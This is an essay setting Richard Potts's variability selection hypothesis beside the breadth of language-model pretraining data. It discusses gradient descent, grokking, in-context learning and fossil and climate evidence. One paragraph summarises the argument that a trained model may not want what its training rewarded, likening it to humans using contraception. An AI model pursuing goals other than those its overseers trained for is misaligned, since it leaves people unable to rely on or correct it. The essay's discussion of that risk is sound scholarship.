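# Variability selection in human evolution and the breadth of pretraining data

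## What is being compared when evolution is set beside pretraining?

Humans can solve problems that none of their ancestors met, and one family of hypotheses attributes this ability to the environments those ancestors lived in. These environments were supposedly too changeable, or too full of novelty, for fixed responses to work, so evolution favoured minds that could work out new solutions. One version is variability selection, the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts's hypothesis that large inconsistencies in selective conditions over many generations favoured versatile traits over habitat-specific ones. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, look a little similar, since they can handle a very wide range of problems and were trained on text about nearly everything. The question is whether varied training text makes networks general in the way that changing environments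 may have made human minds general.

Comparing evolution to pretraining relies on an analogy between natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Both keep some mechanisms and discard others, but they act on quite different things.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, restates three conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in these respects. While all three hold, the make-up of the population shifts. If a fraction $p$ of a finch population has long beaks, and long beaks carry a fitness advantage $s$, then in one generation the fraction changes by

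$$\Delta p = \frac{s\,p\,(1-p)}{1+s\,p}$$

If one finch in ten has a long beak and long-beaked finches have a 5% reproductive advantage, their share of the population rises from 10% to about 10.45% in one generation. Selection changes the population of genomes, as some variants become common and others disappear, but it does not change any individual finch's genome.

Gradient descent works on a single object. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, and a "loss" measures how wrong its outputs are. The training program computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly different (this list of slopes is the gradient $\nabla L$), and then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

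$$w \to w - \eta\,\nabla L$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take a network with one weight that predicts $y$ as $w$ times $x$, and let $w$ be 1. For the example $x=2$, $y=6$ it predicts 2, so its squared error is 16 and the slope of that error is −16. With a step size of 0.05 the weight goes up to 1.8, the prediction becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training repeats this on batch after batch of examples. In a large network the weights jointly implement many mechanisms, and the updates strengthen the ones that lower the loss and weaken the ones that don't.

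Arthur thinks training a network counts as selection under a broad definition, in which a system undergoes "cumulative selection" if its state varies, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the ones just before it. The network's weights meet these conditions, because each training step changes them a lot when the network is far from a good solution and barely changes them when it is near one. Arthur also considers the objection that the variation isn't random, since the gradient points it in a useful direction, and replies that variation in selective breeding is biased too.

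*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) gives a more mathematical version of the same claim. It treats natural selection and gradient descent as cases of one equation, in which change equals a force towards better performance, rescaled by a "metric", plus bias and noise terms. For natural selection, the metric is the pattern of variation in the population, so a population with no heritable variation in some direction cannot move that way, however useful that would be. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction. Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot be used to determine whether the two processes build similar things.

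In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) come closer to showing a direct equivalence. They train a network by randomly mutating its weights and accepting or rejecting each mutation depending on the result. They prove that for small mutations this amounts to gradient descent with random noise, and that averaging over many runs removes the noise. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues on similar grounds that training a network is better described as evolution than as learning.

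But Whitelam and colleagues mutate the network itself, whereas biological mutation changes a genome, from which a brain then has to grow. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Everything that selection built into human brains had to fit in that genome, while gradient descent directly adjusts each of a network's billions of weights.

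### Pretraining, in-context learning and breadth

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model predicts each successive token (typically a word or part of one) in a huge corpus, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), is an old but well-documented model. It had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% from filtered web pages, 22% from a curated collection of linked web pages, 16% from two sets of books and 3% from Wikipedia.

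GPT-3 could do a surprising amount without any further change to its weights. Brown and colleagues gave it words with stray punctuation between the letters and asked for the originals. It got about 8% right with only an instruction, 45% with one worked example in the input, and 67% with a hundred. Solving a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Here and below, a task means a hidden rule that generates a set of examples, such as "remove the stray punctuation". The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still explains in-context learning by comparing zero, one and several demonstrations. The term "learning" goes slightly beyond the original evidence, since Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one seen in training.

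The breadth of training data is how many different topics, formats and underlying tasks it contains. A few million words from cookbooks, court rulings, chess commentary and computer code are broader than ten billion words of weather bulletins. Repeating text adds training but not breadth, as when GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text more than three times.

Bigger corpora tend to be broader, so separating the effects of breadth and quantity takes an experiment that holds quantity fixed. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) reports one using models that work on numerical data instead of text. The models had the same architecture, size and total compute, but trained on between one and 20 data sources. Those trained on a single source became strong specialists and did poorly elsewhere. For text, *Spokes* (2026) compares subsets of web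 data under fixed budgets and finds that choosing documents for their diversity beats choosing them at random. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), very small models predicted children's language better when the same number of words came from more children's environments, but showed no similarly clear gain on tests of grammar. So breadth has effects of its own, but these results don't show what kind of mechanism the broader data produced inside the network. A better score could come from a general ability or from training on data that resembles more of the test.

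### A list of sums and a way of adding

Suppose a pupil faces the same three sums every day: 2 + 3, 14 + 9 and 48 + 76. The pupil can memorise the answers 5, 23 and 124, or learn to add in columns and carry. Both methods earn perfect marks, so a teacher can't tell which one the pupil is using without setting a new sum, such as 51 + 38. The memorised list is a special-purpose response, which works only for the cases that shaped it. Column addition is a general-purpose mechanism, a single process that solves many different problems, including some the pupil never met while learning it.

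A complete list of answers for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and a list for numbers up to 999 has a million. Column addition requires only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Memorizing answers takes less work than learning column addition when only three sums come up, but more when there are thousands of different ones.

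Two pressures can favour the procedure over the list. A long list takes up room, and a list is useless for a sum that isn't on it. Either one needs many cases to do so. But if the list took up no room and already held every future sum, variety alone would never favour the procedure.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measured the pressure towards smaller weights in small networks. Their main task was addition on a clock face with 113 hours, which allows 12,769 possible sums. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favoured solutions that gave equally confident answers with smaller weights. To measure the weights that memorising requires, they trained networks on sums with random answers, where there is no rule to find. The more sums such a network had to store, the larger the weights it needed for the same confidence.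 For networks that had found the real rule, the number of training sums made no difference. Memorising therefore needs smaller weights than the general solution only when the training set is below some critical size.

In a more surprising test, Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the rule and kept training them on a small subset of the same sums. Although the rule still gave the right answer to every sum in the subset, networks trained on subsets below a certain size went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the sums left out dropped sharply to near zero. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also finds a data size below which a small model only memorises, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar threshold in the number of training tasks.

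Varma and colleagues are fairly careful about how far their explanation extends beyond clock arithmetic. It depends on weight decay, but other researchers have seen the same delayed switch to the general solution without weight decay, so something else must be able to cause it. The explanation also assumes one cluster of memorising mechanisms and one of general mechanisms, with nothing in between, whereas a model of ordinary language needs mechanisms for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, each with its own efficiency.

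Real language models do seem to fall in that in-between region. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17, though the model got about 80% of the test right. Its mistakes included forgetting to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than an error in a memorized list. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes an unresolved disagreement about how language models add. On one account they combine many small rules of thumb (a neuron that responds when the result is divisible by 5, say), and on another they run a single algorithm that resembles turning the hands of a clock. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) describes models whose internal representation of numbers improved with training, but whose accuracy still collapsed on sums with more digits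 than they had trained on. Such a mechanism is more general than a list and less general than column addition. It seems best to treat "general-purpose" as a matter of degree and to ask how far from the training cases each mechanism still works.

### Two time scales

The pupil has a choice between storing and working out because somebody who can learn already exists. Evolution had to produce the learner as well, and this brings in a second time scale. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, lays out the sequence. A generation is born. Its members learn throughout their lives, through what Pope counts as billions of steps of learning in total. They die, and what they learned goes with them. Then differences in reproductive success slightly change the balance of traits in the next generation. (Pope is describing animals in general; human culture, which passes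 learning on, complicates the picture.)

Pretraining also has a fast and a slow process. While a model works through an input sequence, its weights stay fixed, but what it has already read changes how it handles the rest. In-context learning happens during this fast process, and the adaptation is lost when the sequence ends. The slow process is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each sequence or batch of sequences. In the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of pretraining data, but holds roughly 320 kilobytes of temporary state for each token of its current input, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year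 ago and the input to working memory.

"Variable" and "changing" are ambiguous unless the time scale is specified. If a lake dries out over five thousand years, any one hominin (a member of the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees) knows it only as a lake or only as a dry basin, whereas a drought in the tenth year of someone's life is a change that the person has to deal with. Text can likewise vary between documents or within one. A French recipe generally stays French and stays a recipe to the end, while the next document may be a computer program. In this case the variety is between documents, and the opening lines of each are a good guide to the rest.

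One way to compare evolution with pretraining is to match a generation to a training update and a lifetime to an input sequence, but people who know the subject dispute this mapping. Steven Byrnes, replying to a question about *natural selection vs gradient descent*, says that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm that then runs within a lifetime. On that view, gradient descent could equally be compared to the learning an animal does during its life, and evolution to the engineers who choose the network's architecture. Patel raises a related objection to Karpathy's description of pretraining as "crappy evolution", saying that evolution passes on a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining seems to pass on the knowledge itself. Karpathy replies that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the circuits that make in-context learning possible.

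### What people infer from the comparison

These distinctions matter mainly because people already use human evolution to predict what trained networks will contain. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* summarises the best-known such argument, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The argument is that evolution selected humans only for reproduction, yet humans happily use contraception, so there is little reason to expect a trained model to want what its training rewarded. The post finds selective breeding a closer match to training than natural selection, since trainers choose what they select for. Pope rejects inferring AI capabilities from evolution, arguing that the human leap in ability had causes specific to evolution.

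If varied conditions select for general-purpose mechanisms in training as well as in evolution, a network trained on very broad data should handle problems unlike anything in that data, and might even contain a search process that someone could direct at one goal after another. If broad data mostly teaches a network many specific skills, its competence should decline where its training data is sparse, and human evolution would be a poor guide to it.

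## What does the variability selection hypothesis claim?

Potts developed the hypothesis while working at Olorgesailie, an ancient lake basin in southern Kenya. In *Climate and human evolution*, a 2016 interview with Climate.gov, he recalls starting there in the mid-1980s as "a total proponent of the savanna hypothesis", the then-standard account in which hominins adapted over generations to open grassland as Africa dried out. But the layers at Olorgesailie did not fit a steady drying. They showed a large lake that disappeared, then volcanic ash, another lake, a severe drought and yet another lake. The big specialised grazers that dominated the fossils had also died out about half a million years ago, while smaller relatives that could change their diet survived. Other researchers had treated such climate swings as noise around the drying trend. Potts came to think that the swings themselves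 had shaped hominins, and he published the idea in 1996.

### Three kinds of explanation

In 1998 Potts, in *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution*, sorted explanations of human traits by the kind of environment they credit.

Habitat-specific explanations attribute human evolution to one type of habitat, or to a steady trend towards one. According to the savanna hypothesis, upright walking, stone tools and larger brains were all responses to life in dry, open country. Supporters of a woodland hypothesis point to Aramis in Ethiopia, where a 4.4-million-year-old hominin was found among fossil seeds of woodland plants. They also note that forest chimpanzees seem to use tools, hunt and share food more than chimpanzees in open country. The two hypotheses contradict each other about where hominins lived, but both require selection in a consistent direction for a very long time.

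Short-term explanations are based on changes that an individual lives through, such as wet and dry seasons, failed rains or disease. Potts quotes two climatologists who note that North American temperatures change far more from winter to summer than the yearly average did between ice ages and warm periods. But seasons recur every year, so an animal can adapt to them much as it would to a fixed habitat, for example by breeding just before the rains.

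Variability selection concerns changes that mostly happen too slowly for any individual to notice. Potts counts 16 major changes to the landscape at Olorgesailie between 992,000 and 493,000 years ago, or one every 31,000 years on average. The average gap was about 3,600 years in one part of the sequence and 65,000 in another. He argues that over such spans a lineage is exposed to a much wider range of conditions than any one member is.

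### How slow change is supposed to build versatility

The mechanism starts from what Potts calls disparity in the "Darwinian optimum", the combination of traits that leaves the most offspring under given conditions. Suppose a valley is wooded for 15,000 years, and its most successful hominins are good climbers who live on fruit. Then the trees disappear, and for the next 15,000 years the most successful are long-distance walkers who dig up roots. Selection favors opposite traits in the same lineage, hundreds of generations apart.

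During each spell, selection favours genes for traits that suit the valley's current conditions. When the valley changes, these genes lose their advantage, and the more tightly a trait depends on one habitat, the worse its owners do. Genes for versatile traits may never be the best in either spell, but they do tolerably in both and survive each changeover better. Potts (1999), in *Variability selection in hominid evolution*, argues that many changeovers eliminate habitat-specific traits and leave versatile ones to accumulate, because versatile traits work each time the surroundings are new. Potts describes this as "a ratcheting up of versatility". A single change from wet to dry couldn't have this effect, since it would only replace one set of specialists with another.

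Potts interprets the major hominin traits as adaptations to changing environments. Early hominins could both climb trees and walk upright for two million years or more, which he takes as an adaptation to a landscape that kept switching between wooded and open. Potts (2014), in *The Environmental Dynamics of Human Evolution*, argues that carrying stones and food helped later toolmakers cope when the location and amount of food changed. Brains grew rapidly between 780,000 and 130,000 years ago, a time of especially large climate swings.

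Potts also argues that if conditions kept changing, selection should have favoured minds that take in highly varied information and produce new responses, and so favoured general-purpose mechanisms over special-purpose responses. Evolutionary psychologists such as John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had proposed that the human mind consists largely of innate devices, each solving a problem that recurred throughout the ancestral past. Potts calls this picture of the past "patently incorrect".

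### The predictions

| Explanation | What does the selecting | What the geological record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat-specific | One habitat, or a lasting trend towards one | Hominin remains stay with one kind of habitat, or move to a new kind and remain there; new traits first appear in that habitat and suit it |
| Short-term variability | Changes within a lifetime | Hominins live in strongly seasonal places; large swings over seasons, decades and centuries accompany the major new traits |
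| Variability selection | Large shifts over many generations | Hominins persist in one locality through very different habitats; major new traits appear while variability is rising and help in many conditions |

Variability selection differs most from its rivals in predicting that hominins persisted when their habitat changed. The hominin fossils at any one level in the rock may all come from a single habitat, and the test is whether hominins were still in the area after that habitat disappeared. Potts's predictions about the earliest hominins are much weaker. He allows that they may have lived in diverse habitats from the start and spread into more, or that they kept to one habitat and only later diversified. Either finding would count as support, so evidence about the first habitats can't do much to refute the hypothesis.

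Potts (2007), in *Environmental hypotheses of Pliocene human evolution*, also predicts that old sets of traits should disappear when variability rises past what they can handle, and that more versatile ones should then appear or spread. He acknowledges that tests of such predictions all depend on events coinciding in time, which alone doesn't establish a cause.

### When the generalist wins

Potts states the mechanism in words, but a small calculation shows when it can work. Suppose a wet-country specialist has a fitness of 1.3 in a wet generation and 0.6 in a dry one, while a generalist has 0.9 in both. (Fitness here means the factor by which a type multiplies in one generation.) The specialist has the higher ordinary average, 0.95 against 0.9. But growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the relevant average is the geometric mean. If wet and dry alternate every generation,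 this is

$$\sqrt{1.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.88$$

for the specialist and 0.90 for the generalist. After 100 generations, the number of generalists for each specialist has grown by a factor of about 6.6. The generalist wins without ever being the best type in a wet year, because the specialist's bad generations cost it more than its good ones earn.

Now let the wet and dry generations come in long runs. After $W$ wet and $D$ dry generations, the ratio of generalists to specialists is

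$$\frac{G}{S} = \frac{G_0}{S_0}\left(\frac{0.9}{1.3}\right)^{W}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{D}$$

where $G_0/S_0$ is the ratio at the start. The order of the generations doesn't appear in this formula, so on paper the generalist still wins in the end. A run of 100 wet generations divides the ratio by about $10^{16}$, and the 100 dry generations that follow multiply it by about $4 \times 10^{17}$, leaving the generalists some 44 times better off.

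But real populations are finite. If a population of a million starts with equal numbers of generalists and specialists, the formula gives less than one surviving generalist after 38 wet generations, or about 950 years at 25 years a generation. That leaves no generalists to benefit when the rains fail. The generalist does even worse if a dry-country specialist is added, because it then loses to a specialist in every spell, wet or dry.

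### The slow-change problem

The penalties in that example are deliberately harsh, but even a much milder one adds up over many generations. A slow wobble of the Earth's axis changes the season in which the planet is closest to the sun, producing a major cycle in East African rainfall that lasts about 21,000 years. Half a cycle is 10,500 years, or 420 generations. If versatility lowers fitness by only 1% while conditions are stable, the ratio of generalists to specialists falls over those 420 generations to $0.99^{420}$, or about 1.5%, of its starting value. The table shows the same calculation for other penalties, and for the shortest and the overall average gaps between upheavals at Olorgesailie.

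| Cost of versatility per generation | Ratio left after 3,600 years | After 10,500 years | After 31,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% | 66% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 49% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 24% | 1.5% | 0.0004% |

If versatility is a simple trait, new mutations can help it survive stable periods. A mutation that arises once in 100,000 births and reduces fitness by 1% will settle at around one carrier in a thousand. Once conditions turn against the specialist, the versatile type needs only about 17 generations to catch up, given the fitnesses used above. Mutation helps less with the traits Potts cares about, which are complex mechanisms that depend on combinations of interacting genes. A single mutation can't restore one of those.

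Asked how an animal that lives for 40 years can adapt to a change that takes thousands, Potts answers that individuals don't evolve but populations do. Sexual reproduction remixes genes every generation, the environment tests the new combinations, and even small advantages spread if they last long enough. This is true, but it explains how slow selection can work when it keeps favoring the same trait, and here it works against versatility for hundreds of generations at a time. Remixing also breaks up good combinations, especially rare ones, whose carriers mostly mate with non-carriers. Potts concedes in the same interview that flexibility "may indeed be difficult to evolve", and turns to the fossil record, where he finds that the major milestones fall in the longest periods of instability. Such a match would be evidence that something linked the two, but it wouldn't explain how versatility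 survived the stable periods.

Potts and Faith (2015) give a more developed answer in *Alternating high and low climate variability*. They accept that versatile organisms can have lower fitness than specialists at first and overtake them only after many generations of heightened variability. They call this aspect of the model controversial, and cite experiments on bacteria and nematode worms in which less competitive organisms succeeded because they had more potential for further adaptation. In the worm experiment, as Potts describes it, laboratory populations experienced temperature extremes at irregular intervals over 160 generations and became better adapted to temperatures that were new to them. This supports the idea that irregular change can prepare a population for new conditions. But the whole experiment was shorter than half of one 420-generation spell, so it tests fast environmental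 change, where the arithmetic already favours generalists.

"Potential for further adaptation" also differs from versatility. A population can cope with change because each member is flexible, or because its genes can shift quickly. Meyers, Ancel and Lachmann (2005) separate the two with a mathematical model in *Evolution of Genetic Potential*. In their model, flexible individuals evolve when the environment is most variable. As variability decreases, individuals become less flexible, but small mutations can quickly give their descendants a new form. If slow climate cycles belong in this second range, they should produce lineages that re-adapt quickly but whose members are not necessarily clever.

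Potts's remaining answers either reduce the disadvantage of versatility or make it useful all the time. Potts suggests that organisms can switch genes on or off according to the environment, keeping a capacity in reserve until it's needed. With a disadvantage of 0.1%, two thirds of the ratio would survive a 10,500-year spell. This seems plausible for many traits, but less so for a large brain, which uses around a fifth of a resting person's energy whether or not the climate is changing. In 2007, Potts also widened the hypothesis to cover variability on every time scale from milliseconds to orbital cycles. Droughts and lean years could then maintain versatility during a "stable" spell, and the slow cycles could increase it further. This is probably the best solution, but it concedes a lot to the short-term explanation that Potts rejected in 1998, because fast changes would now maintain versatility.

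Potts thinks that ecological uncertainty and social competition "surely went hand in hand" in the evolution of the mind. If outwitting rivals is an advantage in both wet and dry periods, a brain that needs a lot of energy can persist through both, but then climate is only part of the reason.

Selection between lineages could also favor versatility. Potts's example in the interview is a giant grazing baboon, *Theropithecus*, which died out in southern Kenya and most of East Africa about 500,000 years ago, while the common baboon, which eats almost anything, still lives there. In *Species selection on variability*, Lloyd and Gould (1993) argue more generally that selection among species can act on how much variation a species contains. Selection between lineages can explain why the surviving ones are versatile, but it requires some to be versatile already, so it can't explain how they became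 so.

### Anticipating the future and following the habitat

A different objection is that selection favours what works now, so it can't prepare a lineage for conditions that haven't arrived. Potts agrees, but replies that the preparation is a by-product of surviving many past upheavals. The lineage carries the traits that got it through them, and some of these will help in the next one.

This reply answers the objection when past conditions recur. But Potts also makes the stronger claim that the resulting traits work in "settings never previously encountered". A hominin that inherited one routine for woodland, another for grassland, and a way to switch between them could survive any number of wet and dry cycles but be unable to cope with tundra. Desmond (2021), in *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity*, describes a related dispute in biology. Some authors treat cognition as an adaptation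 to environmental variety in general, whereas the biologist Massimo Pigliucci insists that flexible traits can only be adaptations to particular patterns of variation. Desmond separates traits that a well-defined pattern of variation selected for from traits that help an organism exploit a new pattern. Potts's claim requires traits selected under past patterns to help with new ones too. That can happen, for instance if working out what is edible takes fewer resources than inheriting a separate routine for every habitat, but variability alone doesn't guarantee it.

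Potts accepts that most organisms follow their habitat when it moves. If the woodland moves 300 kilometres south and the hominins move with it, the climate record will show a dramatic change while the hominins' own conditions stay much the same. He therefore accepts that a wildly fluctuating climate record isn't enough to confirm variability selection. This makes his prediction about persistence especially important, because a species that follows its habitat should vanish from a locality when the habitat does.

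A population's survival in one place through environmental change doesn't prove that it had to adapt to something new. At Combe Grenal, a rock shelter in France, Neanderthals ate mainly red deer for some 40,000 years, through warm and cold periods, while the vegetation changed around them. Potts acknowledges that they may have managed this by using the site only in certain seasons during the cold phases, or by following the herds over long distances.

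### Speciation and extinction

In 2015, Potts and Faith extended the hypothesis from the origin of traits to the times at which whole lineages begin and end. They start from the Earth's orbit, which is sometimes nearly circular and sometimes more stretched. When it is more stretched, the wobble of the Earth's axis alters the monsoon more strongly, so wet and dry phases differ more. They define low variability as any time when the orbit's eccentricity (its departure from a circle) is at least one standard deviation below its average for the past five million years. This leaves eight eras of high variability that each last more than 192,000 years.

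They predict that speciation and extinction rates will both rise when the climate varies more, so the first and last appearances of hominin lineages will cluster in these eras, along with new technologies and migrations. Potts argues in his 2007 chapter that shifting habitats split populations, which can then diverge into new species, and that large climate swings can exceed what an existing lineage can tolerate.

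However, a cluster could have more than one cause. An era of 192,000 years contains about nine wet-dry cycles, and each wet or dry phase still lasts for hundreds of generations, so the slow-change problem applies inside these eras too. New species that appear in them may also be specialists. *Paranthropus*, a group of hominins with huge chewing teeth, first appears about 2.7 million years ago, during one of these eras. Potts suggests that the teeth may have widened its diet, but the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba had earlier counted it among the animals of Africa's spreading dry grasslands.

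## Do climate records, fossils and living species support variability selection?

To test variability selection, researchers need a record of how much conditions varied and another of when hominins changed. Geologists work out past conditions from materials that respond to rain and vegetation. Lake mud contains the shells of diatoms, algae whose species differ with the water's depth and saltiness. Carbon isotopes in leaf waxes and old soils distinguish trees and shrubs from tropical grasses. Wind carries dust from dry land out to sea, and when strong monsoons flood the Nile, dark layers called sapropels form on the Mediterranean seabed. Researchers measure variability by dividing such a record into blocks of time and calculating how widely the values spread within each.

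The fossil record is much patchier. A species must be older than its oldest known specimen by an unknown amount, and that specimen's own date may be uncertain by anything from about a thousand to a hundred thousand years. In *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought* (Stolte, 2022), the anthropologist Andrew Du compares the record to a core drilled through Swiss cheese, where a gap doesn't mean that the cheese has ended.

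### Do new species and tools appear in variable eras?

Potts and Faith derived their eight long eras of high variability from the Earth's orbit, so they checked them against measurements. Their full scheme alternates 32 stages of high variability with 31 of low. In an Arabian Sea core, the variability of the dust rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 changes of stage. Mediterranean sapropels matched the predictions at only 37 of 59 changes, when about 30 would match by chance. Bigger changes in the orbit still tended to go with bigger changes in both records.

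Potts and Faith then listed the first appearances of nine hominin species in East Africa, the last appearances of seven, and seven milestones (five new types of stone tool and two migrations out of Africa). The eight eras fill 43% of the past five million years, so some events would fall in them by chance. They estimated how many by placing the events at random across that period 5,000 times and counting those that fell in the eras each time.

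| Events | Fell in a variable era | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| First appearances of species | 8 of 9 | 2.4% |
| Last appearances of species | 4 of 7 | 69% |
| New tools and migrations | 6 of 7 | 4.1% |

Better preservation in the variable eras doesn't seem to explain this. At Hadar in Ethiopia, the variable era covers about half of the time the sediments span, but only 24 of 114 individuals of the early hominin *Australopithecus afarensis* come from it.

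The result is quite fragile, though. If each event has a 51% chance of landing in an era by luck, moving one of the eight matches out of its era raises the 2.4% to about 10%. That 51% reproduces the reported figure for first appearances almost exactly. Two of the eight are close to the start of their eras. The oldest East African *Homo erectus* dates to between 1.90 and 1.88 million years ago, and its era begins 1.888 million years ago. The oldest *Homo* dates to between 2.80 and 2.75 million years ago, and its era begins 2.795 million years ago. New finds can only make first appearances earlier, which could move either of these into a stage of less variable climate.

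The extinction result clearly contradicts the 2015 version of the hypothesis, which predicted that last appearances would cluster too. Potts and Faith suggest that competition between species may have caused hominin extinctions.

Shultz and Maslin (2013), in *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses*, measured conditions closer to where hominins lived. They studied seven basins in East Africa's Rift Valley that have repeatedly filled with lakes and dried out. For each 50,000-year block of the past three million years, they compared the number of basins that held a lake with the number of hominin species alive in East Africa. Lakes and Mediterranean dust together accounted for about half of the variation in species numbers, and lakes were the stronger predictor. Deep lakes also predicted migrations out of East Africa.

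But this analysis uses the raw species counts, and a species that lives through several blocks is counted in each, so the blocks are not independent. When Shultz and Maslin analysed changes in the number of species instead, they could explain only 18% of the variation, and deep lakes were associated with losses of species rather than gains.

### Did hominins stay when their habitat changed?

Olorgesailie is a good place to test Potts's prediction that hominins stayed on after their habitat disappeared. According to the Leakey Foundation, nearly two dozen layers there, spanning about 700,000 years, contain handaxes and similar tools, known as Acheulean. Potts and Faith count 30 basin-wide changes to the landscape during that time, 21 of them between 1.1 and 0.9 million years ago, within one of their eight eras. Hominins kept returning to the basin throughout, as Potts predicted, but they also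 kept making handaxes, and no new kind of tool appeared there during the least stable 200,000 years of the sequence.

New tools came much later, in layers from about 320,000 years ago that contain the smaller and more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age. The last Acheulean layers before them are about 500,000 years old. The makers of the new tools used pigments and carried obsidian, a volcanic glass, at least 25 to 95 kilometres, whereas earlier toolmakers had moved stone no more than five. Potts, Behrensmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Environmental dynamics during the onset of the Middle Stone Age*, found that the later sites date from a time of larger swings between wet and dry, more earth movements and a very different set of animals. They also found that toolmakers were already choosing stone more carefully, and from a wider area, by 615,000 years ago, when lake and land began to alternate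 faster.

Erosion has removed the record of the 180,000 years in which the change took place. *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution* (Potts, Dommain and colleagues, 2020) uses a 139-metre core drilled in the next basin, 24 kilometres to the south, to fill the gap. Until about 470,000 years ago that basin nearly always had fresh water, with nine dry spells that took up about 5% of the time. It then dried out for about 5,000 years, and a shallow, salty lake followed for more than 60,000. The core records eight dry spells between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago. From about 400,000 years ago the vegetation began to swing between woodland and grassland. Around the same time, other species replaced roughly 85% of the region's mammal species. Smaller animals that needed less water, or could eat both leaves and grass, took over from the giant grazers.

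Olorgesailie is probably the best case for the hypothesis, since unreliable resources, versatile animals and new tools all appear there within the same 180,000 years. But the core contains no tools, so nobody knows whether the Middle Stone Age began there before or after the environmental swings. Changes in the Earth's orbit explain only 11–17% of the variation in the core. Potts and colleagues attribute much of the rest to faulting, which broke the region into small basins whose lakes rose and fell more easily. Other researchers interpret a core from a basin less than 20 kilometres away as a record of steady drying. Potts and colleagues accept that the new tools may have originated elsewhere and only taken hold at Olorgesailie when resources became unreliable.

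Their explanation for the tools relies partly on data from more than 150 recent hunter-gatherer societies, which show that people with less predictable resources put more work into tools, travel further for supplies and depend more on distant allies. They do so without genetic change, so the toolmakers at Olorgesailie may have done the same, using flexibility that had evolved earlier for other reasons.

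Newer evidence from early tools is similarly mixed. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,290 stone artefacts excavated at Namorotukunan in northern Kenya, from levels about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years old. The tools are Oldowan, mostly simple sharp flakes. Estimated annual rainfall at the site fell from as much as 855 millimetres to below 300, and wildfires became more common. Through 300,000 years of these changes, toolmakers kept striking similar flakes and choosing the same fine-grained rock.

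So a simple technology could stay much the same through a lot of environmental change. It is less clear that its makers lived in very different habitats, because the tool-bearing levels all formed in relatively dry episodes. Rivers began bringing suitable cobbles to the area only about 2.7 million years ago, and Braun and colleagues think that a lack of stone could explain why the area has no earlier tools. If so, the first tools there mark the arrival of suitable stone rather than a new ability. The finds also affect the statistics in the table above, for which Potts and Faith dated the first Oldowan tools to about 2.55 million years ago. The 2.75-million-year-old level still falls inside the variable era, but another Kenyan site, Nyayanga, could be as old as 2.9 million years, which would put it in the quiet stage before.

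Other evidence also supports the idea that *Homo* came to tolerate many habitats. Potts and Faith report that pollen from around four layers of tools in northern China, between 1.66 and 1.34 million years old, ranges from about 60% dry-grassland plants to almost entirely woodland plants. In 2023, Elke Zeller and colleagues matched hominin sites from the past three million years to vegetation simulated by a climate model. They found that early African hominins lived mostly in open grassland and dry shrubland, while later *Homo* occupied a wider range of habitats.

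But Zeller's team also found that hominins favoured places where several kinds of vegetation grew close together. A group that can walk from woodland to grassland in a day encounters varied habitats within a lifetime, even in a stable climate, so this finding fits the short-term explanations at least as well as Potts's. In 2025 Emily Hallett and colleagues found that the range of habitats *Homo sapiens* used in Africa began to widen substantially only about 70,000 years ago, long after brains had reached roughly their present size.

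### Did other mammals respond to variability?

If variable climates speed up the turnover of species, they should do so in other large mammals too, which have left far more fossils than hominins. Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough test of this kind in *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*. They combined 31 environmental records from 17 locations in and around Africa. Records such as pollen counts and dust are in different units, so they put each record on a common scale, measured its spread within each block of time and averaged the results. Variability had been rising since about 3.7 million years ago, and it also rose and fell in a cycle of about 400,000 years, as expected from the Earth's orbit.

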